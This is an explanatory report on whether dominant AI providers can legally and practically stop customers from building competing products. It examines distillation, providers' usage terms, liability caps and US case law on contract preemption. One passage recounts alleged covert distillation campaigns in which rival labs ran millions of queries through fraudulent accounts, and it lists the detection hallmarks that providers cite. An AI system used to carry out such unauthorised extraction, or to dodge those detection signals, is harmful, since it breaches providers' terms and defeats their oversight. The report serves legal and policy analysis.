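# Can a Dominant AI Provider Restrict What Customers Build with Its Models?

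## How access to AI models is sold and what a restriction on building means

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and most businesses that use these models rent access to them. A law firm's research software and a programmer's coding assistant may both send requests to the same model, running on computers that neither the firm nor the programmer owns. The company that develops a model and sells access to it is the provider, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Providers attach conditions to the sale, including competing-use clauses, which bar customers from using the service or its output to build something that competes with the provider.

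Whether a provider can enforce such a condition depends partly on contract, intellectual property and competition law. It also depends on which breaches the provider can detect and which other providers the customer could use.

### API access and open weights

Stucke and Ezrachi explain in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that a foundation model has learned from a broad body of text, images or other data and can serve as the base for many applications. By contrast, a model that a bank trains to predict loan defaults does only that. Training a foundation model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

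Most frontier providers keep their models' weights secret and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt, which might combine a user's question with the customer's own instructions and a few documents. The model processes the prompt on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and the customer gets back text, code or other output. Because every request runs on these computers, the provider can decline the next one. Stucke and Ezrachi note that the customer never sees the model's code, training data or weights. They also warn of lock-in. As a model adapts its responses to a particular developer or that developer's users, the switching cost rises, meaning what the customer would lose in money, time and quality by moving to another supplier.

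With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, usually under a licence, and anyone can download and run the model. Meta used both methods in October 2026. According to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta cannot stop someone who has downloaded Muse Spark Open from running it by closing an account, so any limit on what that person builds has to come from the licence. A developer that publishes a model's weights may still withhold other parts of it. Stucke and Ezrachi cite computer scientists who criticised Meta for calling its earlier Llama 2 model open source while withholding the training data and training code.

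### Outputs, fine-tuning and distillation

Most customers show a model's outputs to their users or feed the outputs into other software. But a customer can also use the outputs as data to train another model.

One way to use them is fine-tuning, which further trains a model that has finished its main training, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. A company that wants a model to spot unusual clauses in leases might fine-tune one on a few thousand clauses, each labeled with the right answer. Lawyers could write those answers, or a stronger model could do it at far lower cost.

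Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The developer of the new model writes many prompts, sends them to the stronger model and stores the responses. It then adjusts the new model's parameters until that model tends to give similar responses. The stronger model can also grade the new model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects when a competitor distills its models without permission.

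Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures come from the company that says it was harmed, though other companies make similar complaints. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the word "attack" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that lack the original developer's authorisation, although the training technique is the same with or without permission.

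In distillation, the original weights stay with the provider. The new model gains abilities in the areas the prompts covered but may stay weak elsewhere, so it is a partial copy, made from outputs that the provider itself sent to the customer.

### Three things a provider may want to prevent

Providers complain most about customers copying a model through its outputs, which is also the use that threatens them most directly. A competitor that copies a frontier model this way, known as distillation, gets part of the benefit of the original research without paying for it and can then sell the resulting model for less.

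A customer can also use the model to help build a rival model without training the rival on its output. For example, the model might write the training code, find errors in it or design the tests. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes two disputes of roughly this sort. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which was using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to help train and test its own model. The xAI case is the clearer example, because OpenAI was mostly measuring a competitor's product, as companies in many industries do.

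Providers have more reason to worry about this use as models get better at research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing to mean that the core of its business plan is building AI that improves its own successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If that is right, a provider that sells a competing laboratory the use of its model for AI research is selling the capability it expects to win with.

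The remaining use is building a rival application on top of the model. The customer does not need to train anything. It pays for every request, and its product improves whenever the provider's model does. A provider would normally want as many of these customers as it could find. It has a reason to object only if it sells a similar product, as providers increasingly do.

Brookings traces this to the economics of the industry. The leading models have converged in ability, which pushes their prices down, while the data centres behind them cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton lawyer whom Brookings cites, argues that model developers need revenue from applications to justify the spending. Coding was the first of these applications. Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, competing directly with Cursor, one of its best customers. By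 early 2026 Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held over 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. Claude Code has since passed both rivals in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved into other markets with tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software and information to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then added so many features shortly before release that it competed with their products. Figma pulled out. OpenAI also competes with many of its customers through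 its coding product, Codex. By October Anthropic was saying openly that it may compete with application startups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

Many companies compete with their own customers, often harmlessly. Amazon competes with the merchants on its site, and Apple with the developers in its app store. According to Brookings, the danger comes when a company controls an input that its rivals need and can degrade or withhold it while keeping full access for itself.

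### The argument in five premises

A provider can stop a particular customer from building a particular thing if five premises hold:

1. The provider has a legal right to forbid the use.
2. No law obliges the provider to supply the customer anyway.
3. The provider can tell forbidden use from permitted use.
4. The provider can impose a cost that deters the customer.
5. The customer cannot get similar capability elsewhere.

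Premises 1 and 2 are about the law. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are about practical matters, although premise 4 also depends on the law when the cost is damages awarded by a court.

If all five premises hold, the provider can restrict what customers build. If one fails, it may still be able to do so in part. For example, if premise 1 fails because the contract term is unenforceable, the provider cannot sue for breach. But if premise 2 holds, it can usually still close the customer's account, because a business may ordinarily choose its customers.

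How much premise 5 matters depends on the provider's aim. If the provider only wants to keep its own model out of a competitor's work, it doesn't matter whether the competitor can buy from someone else. If it wants to prevent the competing product from existing, its success depends on what alternatives the competitor has. Brookings is addressing this second aim when it argues that a refusal to deal, meaning a firm's decision not to supply another firm, can eliminate a rival only if the rival has no other supplier to turn to. In March 2026 it judged that a coding-app developer cut off by Anthropic could move to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google.

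The practical premises also affect one another. Suppose a customer would gain G from a forbidden use, has a probability p of being caught, and would lose L if caught. A customer that thinks only about money holds back when p × L is greater than G. If the gain is $1 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the loss has to exceed $10 million to deter that customer. Better detection raises p, and damages raise L. A good alternative supplier lowers L, since losing the account then means little more than the trouble of switching. It also lowers G, because a customer that can get the same help elsewhere gains less by breaking the rules.

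Dominance means market power great enough that a firm can act largely free of competitive pressure (US law uses the term "monopoly power"). The further a provider pulls ahead, the fewer substitutes its customers have, which strengthens premise 5. But the same lead could weaken premise 2, because competition law imposes its heaviest duties on dominant firms. In some circumstances these include a duty to supply an essential facility, which is an input that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese-language article by 龙 from August 2026, concludes that Anthropic, as the leader in API sales, would face a large-scale antitrust investigation if it held back its best models to hinder competitors.

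A truly dominant AI provider is still partly hypothetical. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Brookings, estimates that Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. For now, each of the three faces two strong competitors, which weakens premise 5 and strengthens premise 2.

### Three test customers

The premises are easier to judge against a hypothetical example in which three customers buy API access from the same provider, which also sells its own legal tool and coding tool.

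The first is a legal-software firm. It sends the model 50,000 old contracts, asks it to label each one as a lease, a loan, an employment agreement and so on, and trains a small document classifier on the labels. The classifier then sorts new documents on the firm's own computers for almost nothing. This is distillation by the definition above, but the classifier cannot draft a clause or answer a question, and nobody would buy it in place of a frontier model. The provider still loses some business because the firm now sends it fewer requests, and the firm's software may compete with the provider's legal tool. Whether a ban on competing use covers the classifier is a question under premise 1. The case also raises a problem for premise 3, because Anthropic lists massive volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of a distillation attack, and 50,000 near-identical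 labelling requests have both features. Some real companies have gone further. 龙 reports that Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, and Cursor have begun training their own models as their suppliers become competitors.

The coding-tool firm sells an assistant that reads and edits programmers' code. It trains no model and sends each request to the provider's model. The provider's own coding tool competes for the same buyers. The provider can easily tell what the firm does, because the firm advertises it, and could end the arrangement in an afternoon. Whether the provider can restrict the firm therefore depends on whether the law would make it keep supplying a rival (premise 2) and on how good the other models are (premise 5). In a similar case, iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor* reports that OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX acquired Cursor.

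The new laboratory wants to build a general-purpose model that rivals the provider's. It uses the provider's model to write and debug its training code but does not train on the model's outputs. A term that bans training on outputs would not cover this, but a term that bans building competing models might. Premise 3 is the greater difficulty, because much of the code that trains a frontier model resembles the code that trains a hospital's image classifier. The provider may be unable to tell from a request to fix a bug which of the two the customer is building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded the general problem in an interview that Brookings quotes, saying that Anthropic is "not perfectly good" at preventing other companies that build coding models from using its models internally.

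## What the providers' usage terms forbid

A provider's legal right to forbid a use (premise 1) normally begins with the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (the SpaceX company that now offers xAI's Grok models) all limit what customers may build. Their clauses differ in whether they restrict what a customer does with outputs or any use of the service, and in whether they protect the provider only against competing models or against any competing product.

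### What each clause covers

The OpenAI Services Agreement, which covers businesses and developers, bars customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". That wording comes from the version that took effect on May 31, 2025, and closely follows OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, and was still current on October 21, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

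The clause bans more than training on outputs, because it uses the word "develop". Output means anything the service returns, so a bug fix or a test plan counts as well as a training example. But the clause covers only models, so a customer that builds a rival application without developing a model does not break it.

OpenAI also allows two uses under the heading "Permitted Exception". A customer may use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as it does not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties. A customer may also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services. Both exceptions were already in the 2023 terms.

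Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services", which include the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models. Because the rule restricts use of the service, a customer can break it without keeping any output, for instance by using Gemini to measure how well its own competing model performs. But the rule covers only models that compete with Google's developer services, which are a small part of what Google sells. In May 2024 the terms also barred customers from using the Gemini API to power another API, but the later wording omits this ban. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* still lists competitive model development among the prohibited uses. The latest change, which ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to September 3, 2026, only replaced the name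 of one Gemini model with its successor's.

Anthropic's clause is the broadest of the four. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the services "to build a competing product or service" or from reselling them, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The clause mentions training a rival model only as an example, after the word "including", and another provision states that this word is not limiting. The terms have no general effective date and bind each customer from when it first accepts them or first uses the service.

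The approval exception directly follows the words about reselling, so it could apply to reselling alone or to the whole list. This ambiguity may matter little in practice, since Anthropic can always waive its own rule. However, the clause gives no criteria or procedure for approval.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, last updated on October 27, bars customers from using output to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless their order form expressly permits it. The order form records what a particular customer has bought, so a large customer can try to negotiate an exception there. The clause does not mention competition. Before SpaceXSI took over, xAI's *Terms of Service* barred customers from using a service to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with any Service", though another xAI business agreement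 allowed such uses if the order form approved them. In the October version, the section that used to contain xAI's ban instead refers customers to an Acceptable Use Policy. SpaceXSI may update that policy, so customers have to keep checking it for other limits on what they build.

Consumers accept different contracts from business customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, and its *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid people to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Neither document's list of prohibited uses has the exception for classifiers that business customers get. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, also updated on October 27, leave most prohibited uses to the Acceptable Use Policy. Google's general terms cover its consumer products, according to its *List of services & service-specific additional terms*. Anthropic has separate consumer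 terms for Claude.ai.

OpenAI extends its ban to some companies that don't buy its models. A business can offer an app inside ChatGPT, for example to take restaurant bookings, and ChatGPT sends the app requests on behalf of users. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* forbid the app's developer from using those requests to develop competing models.

### Reverse engineering and automated extraction

The same contracts also ban some conduct whether or not the customer competes with the provider. OpenAI prohibits reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", or attempts to reconstruct a model by studying its answers. Google forbids customers to extract or replicate any component of its services, including the underlying models, and Anthropic forbids them to reverse engineer or duplicate its services. SpaceXSI classes its models as confidential information and forbids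 customers to reverse engineer anything confidential.

It's unclear how much ordinary distillation these bans cover. Suppose a hospital distills a frontier model so that its doctors can use a cheaper version. The hospital isn't competing with the provider, but the provider could argue that the hospital has replicated part of the model. The hospital could answer that it copied some abilities but learned nothing about the original's weights or code.

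Rules on automated extraction depend more on how the customer collects the outputs than on how they are used. OpenAI's business agreement prohibits extracting data except "as permitted through the Services", so a program that sends thousands of ordinary API requests seems acceptable. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit any automatic or programmatic extraction of outputs. Someone who writes a script to collect answers from the ChatGPT website breaks those terms, even if the answers are only for a private spelling quiz.

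### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that publishes its weights can put similar limits in the licence. xAI's Community License, which covers Grok 2, forbids users to train, create or improve any foundational, large language or general-purpose model with the published materials or their outputs. Users may still modify and fine-tune xAI's own model within the licence's terms. They may also train a narrow model, such as one that sorts documents, which SpaceXSI's API terms would forbid. SpaceXSI has since applied the same licence to the text of Grokipedia, its online encyclopedia, though some articles may also carry a Creative Commons licence.

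DeepSeek took the opposite approach when it released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as copies keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also said that users were free to distill R1 into other models. A laboratory can therefore train on R1's outputs without breaking DeepSeek's terms, though it gets the abilities of R1 and not those of a newer frontier model.

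### The three test customers under each clause

The table shows how each provider's business terms apply to the legal-software firm with its classifier, the coding-tool firm, and the new laboratory that uses the model to write its training code. As before, the provider sells its own legal and coding tools.

| Customer | OpenAI (May 2025 wording) | Google | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
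| Legal-software firm | Allows the classifier for internal use; unclear if the firm sells it | Probably allows it | Unclear; depends on whether the firm's software "competes" | Forbids it unless the order form permits it |
| Coding-tool firm | Allows it | Allows it | Appears to forbid it without approval | Output clause allows it; the Acceptable Use Policy may add limits |
| New laboratory | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "train" |

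The classifier gets four different answers, although it's the least threatening of the three projects. Under OpenAI's terms, the firm is safe while it keeps the classifier in-house. If it sells software that includes the classifier, it probably loses the exception, but to establish a breach OpenAI would still have to show that a model which can only sort documents competes with something OpenAI offers. The same point helps the firm under Google's terms, since nobody would buy the classifier in place of the Gemini API. Anthropic has a better argument, because it could compare its legal tool with the firm's whole product and treat the classifier as a component.

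The coding-tool firm has trouble mainly with Anthropic's terms. They permit customers to use Claude "to power products and services" for their own users, which describes a coding assistant, but the ban on building competing products limits that permission. The firm might argue that its own engineers built the assistant and that it merely runs on Claude, so the firm has not accessed Claude "to build" anything. That reading would leave the ban with little effect on applications, and Anthropic would presumably resist it.

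Whether these terms restrict the new laboratory depends on the verb each provider uses. Code that a model writes is output, and the laboratory uses it to develop a competing model, so OpenAI's clause applies even though the laboratory never trains on OpenAI's text. SpaceXSI forbids using output "to train" a model. Most readers would take this to mean using output as training data, but read literally it could also cover a training script, because people use the script to train a model.

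A breach might cost the laboratory less than it expects. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, with no exception for competing use. On that wording, if the laboratory spent $200,000 on Claude in that period, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 in damages, however much it lost in sales to the rival model. It could also ask a court to order the laboratory to stop. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks its use restrictions, but it sets a similar cap on the total, which does not apply to wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI's cap does not apply to wilful misconduct or to breaches of its Acceptable Use Policy. These caps lower L, the loss that a customer expects if the provider catches it.

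### How the meaning of "competing" widens

A competing-use clause can cover more customers over time without any change in its wording. Under Anthropic's present clause, a coding assistant built on Claude would have been an ordinary application in 2024 and become a competing product in 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Anthropic's later legal and financial tools had the same effect on software in those fields.

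Anthropic promises 30 days' notice before most changes to its terms and does not apply changes retroactively. Neither promise helps a customer when Anthropic enters its market, because Anthropic does so by launching a product, without changing the terms. The customer may learn from a press release that it now competes with Anthropic.

OpenAI's expansion has a narrower effect because its clause covers only models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, now include sections on healthcare, financial services, code, website building, business listings and agents that make purchases. A company can sell medical software that runs on OpenAI's models without breaking the clause. But if it uses OpenAI's outputs to train a small model that answers doctors' questions, that model may now compete with ChatGPT for Healthcare. A signed order form gives a customer some protection from later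 changes to OpenAI's text, but none from growth in the "products and services" the text refers to. Google's clause is more stable because it names the services that count.

A customer can also become a competitor by changing owners, as Cursor did when SpaceX acquired it, even though it was still selling much the same coding tool. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 28, 2026) proposed November 12 as the final day of supply, the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking the contract. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, given what it called its experience of Elon Musk's companies violating contracts.

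The customer bears most of this risk. It has to invest in a product before it knows which markets its supplier will enter, and Anthropic may suspend the customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the clause, without being liable for the lost business. Courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic tries to avoid this rule by stating in its terms that neither side counts as the drafter. That makes the vagueness of "competing" riskier for the customer.

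But Anthropic has not used the clause against every product it appears to cover. Cursor was still offering Claude in January 2026, almost a year after Claude Code began to compete with it. Providers earn money from customers like Cursor and would lose it to other providers if they drove those customers away. The clause therefore leaves an application company with something like a permission that Anthropic can withdraw. A large customer can ask for written approval and may get it, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms and hope that its supplier stays out of its market.

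### Owning outputs and being free to use them

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI limit how business customers can use outputs, but they agree in the same contracts that the customers own those outputs. The contracts also assign the provider's rights in the outputs to the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights "if any", which is a sensible precaution because it's uncertain whether anyone holds copyright in machine-written text.

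The legal-software firm owns its 50,000 labels, but SpaceXSI's terms forbid it to train a classifier on them. These provisions are compatible because ownership gives the firm rights against everyone, while the restriction is a promise it made to one company. Similarly, a homeowner can promise a neighbour not to run a bar in the house and still own it outright.

But these terms bind only those who agree to them. If the legal-software firm publishes its labels and a laboratory with no account trains a model on them, the laboratory has made no promise to the provider. Providers try to prevent this through their customers. OpenAI requires a customer not to permit its own users to break the restrictions, Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt at the restricted conduct, and SpaceXSI requires customers to put equally protective terms in their contracts with users. These requirements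 still don't create a contract between the provider and a stranger who finds the labels online.

The restrictions may also end with the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the provisions that continue after the contract ends, and the ban on developing competing models is not among them. A former customer with a large store of old outputs could argue that it may train on them. Anthropic's list also omits its use restrictions, but it includes any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", and Anthropic could argue that this covers them.

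Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs to the customer "subject to" compliance with its terms, so a customer that builds a competing product might not receive those rights at all. OpenAI's assignment has no such condition, but its service terms exclude the audio of ChatGPT's voice conversations from the assignment and limit that audio to non-commercial use. Keeping ownership of an output controls it more directly than assigning it and then restricting its use, but few companies would pay for code or contracts that their supplier still owned.

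### What Newman and Sawicki found

Competing-use clauses appear in contracts that favour the provider in many other ways. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 widely available generative AI tools and found that all of them came with online terms. They studied terms on copyright, disputes and changes to the contract, but not bans on competing use, so their figures can't show how common those bans are.

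Newman and Sawicki found that the vast majority of providers take a licence to whatever users submit, often for almost any purpose. Nearly all the contracts also require users to compensate the provider in some circumstances, for example if a user submits material without the necessary rights. Business customers often get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend paying business customers against certain copyright claims over outputs, but Newman and Sawicki found that the high-profile providers give ordinary users no such protection.

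The AI contracts' terms on disputes are milder than the professors' overall criticism might suggest. About 51% of the contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, and 47% bar class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in an earlier survey of online terms across other industries. Many of the AI contracts exempt intellectual property disputes from arbitration, which the professors describe as unusual elsewhere. Most also limit the damages a user can claim.

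The overwhelming majority of the contracts studied let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A customer that checks the clause on competing use before building its product may therefore find a stricter one in force by the time it launches.

Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers to void some one-sided terms and to consider penalties for companies that use them. They favour penalties because earlier research found that unenforceable terms can still frighten people into complying. A competing-use clause could have the same effect on a start-up that can't afford a lawsuit, whatever a court would decide.

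## Whether courts would enforce a ban on competing use

A competing-use clause supports premise 1 only if a court would enforce it. No frontier provider appears to have sued a customer for breaking one, so any prediction has to rely on older disputes over software, databases and websites. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientist Henderson and the Stanford law professor Lemley, makes the fullest case against enforcement. It argues that American courts would often refuse to enforce such terms, and would be right to refuse.

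The argument against enforcement is strongest for terms posted on a free website. A provider that sued a paying API customer in the United States would have a fair chance of proving that the customer made an enforceable promise, though it might not recover much money. It would have a very weak claim against someone who got the outputs from somebody else.

### The steps of a contract claim

The provider would first have to prove that the customer agreed to its terms. Most American courts require only reasonable notice, such as a conspicuous link on a site's front page, according to Henderson and Lemley. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms before they can open an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta lost a claim because Bright Data, a company that collects web data, had copied public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. An API customer can't use that defence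 because it needs an account to send requests. A company that opens accounts under false names has also accepted the terms, but the provider has to work out whom to sue.

The provider then has to prove a breach. If the clause is vague, the two sides could spend much of a trial arguing over whether a contract-drafting tool competes with a chatbot. If the clause restricts the use of outputs, the provider also has to prove that the customer used them. A resemblance between the customer's model and the provider's is weak evidence, because both may have been trained on the same public text, which now includes many ChatGPT answers that other people posted online.

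The provider has better evidence in its own logs, which record what each account asked for. Once a lawsuit begins, the provider can also demand the customer's training records and question its engineers under oath. Some companies may not deny the use. Gadget Review's *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models While Suing Them* reports one such admission. Competing use is therefore easier to prove against an American company than against a foreign one that can ignore the court.

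Damages are harder to recover. Contract law tries to put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. Suppose a rival model built with the provider's outputs earns $10 million in its first year, and the provider proves that it would otherwise have earned 40% of that money. It has lost $4 million in revenue, and if serving those buyers would have cost $2 million, its lost profit is $2 million. The provider still has to show that the rival made those sales because of the provider's outputs rather than the rival's own engineering. Even then, Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at a year's fees.

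A provider may therefore care more about an injunction, a court order to stop the competing use. American courts usually grant one only when money would not make up for the harm. The provider could argue that nobody can put a price on a lost technical lead, and it might also argue that its own liability cap makes damages inadequate. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a judge may treat a cap on damages as a reason why money is inadequate. An American judge might reject that argument because the provider wrote the cap itself.

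Whether a court would enforce the ban also depends on the scope of the order. A provider can stop a customer from sending requests by closing the account, but it needs a court order to stop the sale of a finished model or have the weights destroyed. Before granting such an order, a judge would want strong proof that the model's abilities came from the breach.

### Why a contract stops at the customer

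Usage terms bind only those who accept them, a rule that lawyers call privity. If a broker buys Claude answers from paying users and sells them to a laboratory with no Anthropic account, Anthropic may have a claim against the users or the broker, but the laboratory has not breached any contract with Anthropic. A copyright or patent owner, by contrast, can sue anyone who infringes.

Henderson and Lemley consider whether the restriction could bind people who later receive the outputs. Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to a particular object or piece of software against later owners. But a provider doesn't attach a contract to each output, and it usually disclaims ownership of the outputs. The customer who first shared them isn't always in breach either, since providers generally allow sharing.

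The provider could instead sue the laboratory for interference, the tort of deliberately causing someone to break a contract. The provider would have to show that the laboratory knew about the customer's contract and intended the breach. That is plausible if the laboratory hired the broker to collect answers, and much less so if it downloaded a public dataset. Variant's *License to Distill* describes a trade in resold outputs and predicts that providers will find it hard to hold these buyers liable. Variant is an investment firm that favours distillation as a check on the largest laboratories, but its point about privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties, is orthodox contract law.

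### Henderson and Lemley's argument

The argument begins with the claim that providers own no copyright in outputs. The US Copyright Office registers only work with a human author, and its 2023 guidance compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style chooses the topic, but the machine generates the rhymes and the words. Any claim to the result would belong to a user who wrote an unusually creative prompt or reworked the text afterwards, not to the provider.

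Henderson and Lemley think the weights are probably uncopyrightable too, because an automated process sets the billions of numbers and no person chooses them one by one. The numbers also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and American copyright doesn't protect procedures. Copyright does protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though it also looks like meaningless numbers. Henderson and Lemley say object code differs from weights because it is a translation of text that a programmer wrote.

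They also reject the fallback theory that the weights are a protected compilation of the training data, because gathering whatever is available on the web takes little creative selection and most of the material belongs to other people. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model, but a user can usually run the same weights with different software.

If all this is right, there may be nothing to license, because a copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe. An owner can sue for infringement when a user breaks the licence's conditions, but only if the copying would infringe without the licence. This matters most for open-weight models. The limits in xAI's licence for Grok 2 would bind only people who had accepted them as a contract, and someone who downloaded a copy from a third party might never have done so. The premise about outputs rests on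 the Copyright Office's established practice, while the one about weights is more of a prediction.

The final premise concerns preemption, the rule that federal law, such as copyright, displaces conflicting state law, such as contract law. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright (express preemption), and courts can also set aside state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute (conflict preemption). A ban on training with outputs controls who may copy them and make new things from them, as copyright does. Congress left some material unprotected so that the public could use it, and on this view a company should not be able to restrict that use by posting terms.

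Copyright law can preempt a state-law claim over copying even when the copied material, such as facts, isn't protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat machine-written text the same way, though they concede that no case had decided the point when they wrote. If a court held that text without a human author falls outside copyright's subject matter altogether, express preemption would not block the provider's contract claim.

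The professors also argue that the ban is unfair. Providers defend training on the public's writing as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, yet they forbid others to train on their models' output. A judge may dislike this inconsistency, but it doesn't show that a particular customer's promise is void.

### ProCD, Genius and X Corp.

American courts disagree on the preemption premise. The case that helps providers most is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1996. ProCD sold discs of listings gathered from more than 3,000 telephone directories and licensed a cheap consumer version for non-commercial use only. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright but still enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook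 reasoned that a copyright restricts everyone while a contract affects only the people who make it, so the rights they create are not equivalent.

Many courts follow *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley object that the licence was a take-it-or-leave-it form and that the court never ruled on conflict preemption, although the parties had argued it. Still, the facts resemble those of a competing-use case because a customer paid for access to unprotected information and then used it for a commercial purpose that the contract prohibited.

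The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms by showing Genius's transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that the contract claim was an attempt to control copying and that the Copyright Act displaced it.

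Henderson and Lemley call the Genius case "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, which seems too strong. Genius showed its pages to any visitor and tried to bind them by posting terms, whereas an API customer opens an account and pays for each request. The ruling was also a summary order, which does not bind the same court in later cases, so it shows how some judges in New York may reason but doesn't settle the law even there.

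*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) relied on conflict preemption instead. Bright Data had copied public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X had only a non-exclusive licence to those posts from its users. Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, found that X was using standard terms to build a private copyright system. The terms would have excluded people from material that X did not own and removed the fair use defence. Variant points out that X also failed to show a loss from the access itself, because the only harm it pleaded came from the copying and selling.

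Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning applies to AI providers' terms on every point. But Alsup expressly excluded contracts negotiated at arm's length between two sophisticated parties from his reasoning, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

Anthropic has argued for preemption. When Reddit sued it for scraping (copying web pages with automated software) in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 the federal court held that none of the claims was preempted for the purpose of federal jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, Variant reports. The ruling helps anyone who wants to enforce terms of use. Anthropic can still argue that its own terms are not preempted, but the other side would cite its earlier argument against it.

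### A paid service needs no copyright behind it

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a provider sells a service and can ask for a promise in return. Companies often do this with information they don't own. A consultant may give a client a list of market prices on the condition that the client not pass it to competitors, and nobody asks whether the list is copyrighted. A customer's promise to an AI provider works the same way. It binds only that customer, who gets the use of expensive computers in exchange.

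Some competing-use clauses also have little to do with copying. The coding-tool firm would break Anthropic's clause by selling a competing product, even if it deleted every answer after showing it to a user. A customer could break Google's by using Gemini to test a competing model. Because these clauses restrict conduct that copyright doesn't cover, a court would find it harder to conclude that they merely duplicate copyright.

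The customer's payment may not save the provider's claim from preemption. Even courts that take preemption seriously have enforced promises to pay for an idea, because copyright does not include a general right to payment. But in a competing-use case the customer has already paid, and the provider is suing over a separate promise, such as a promise not to train on the answers. A New York judge could still treat that promise as a ban on copying.

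Whether the two companies negotiated the clause matters more. If they did, the contract looks like the kind that Alsup set aside. Variant expects providers to move toward negotiated business deals partly for this reason. Such a deal can also require a customer to impose the same limits on its own users. A start-up that clicks "accept" on standard terms is somewhere in between, because it is a paying business but has no chance to bargain.

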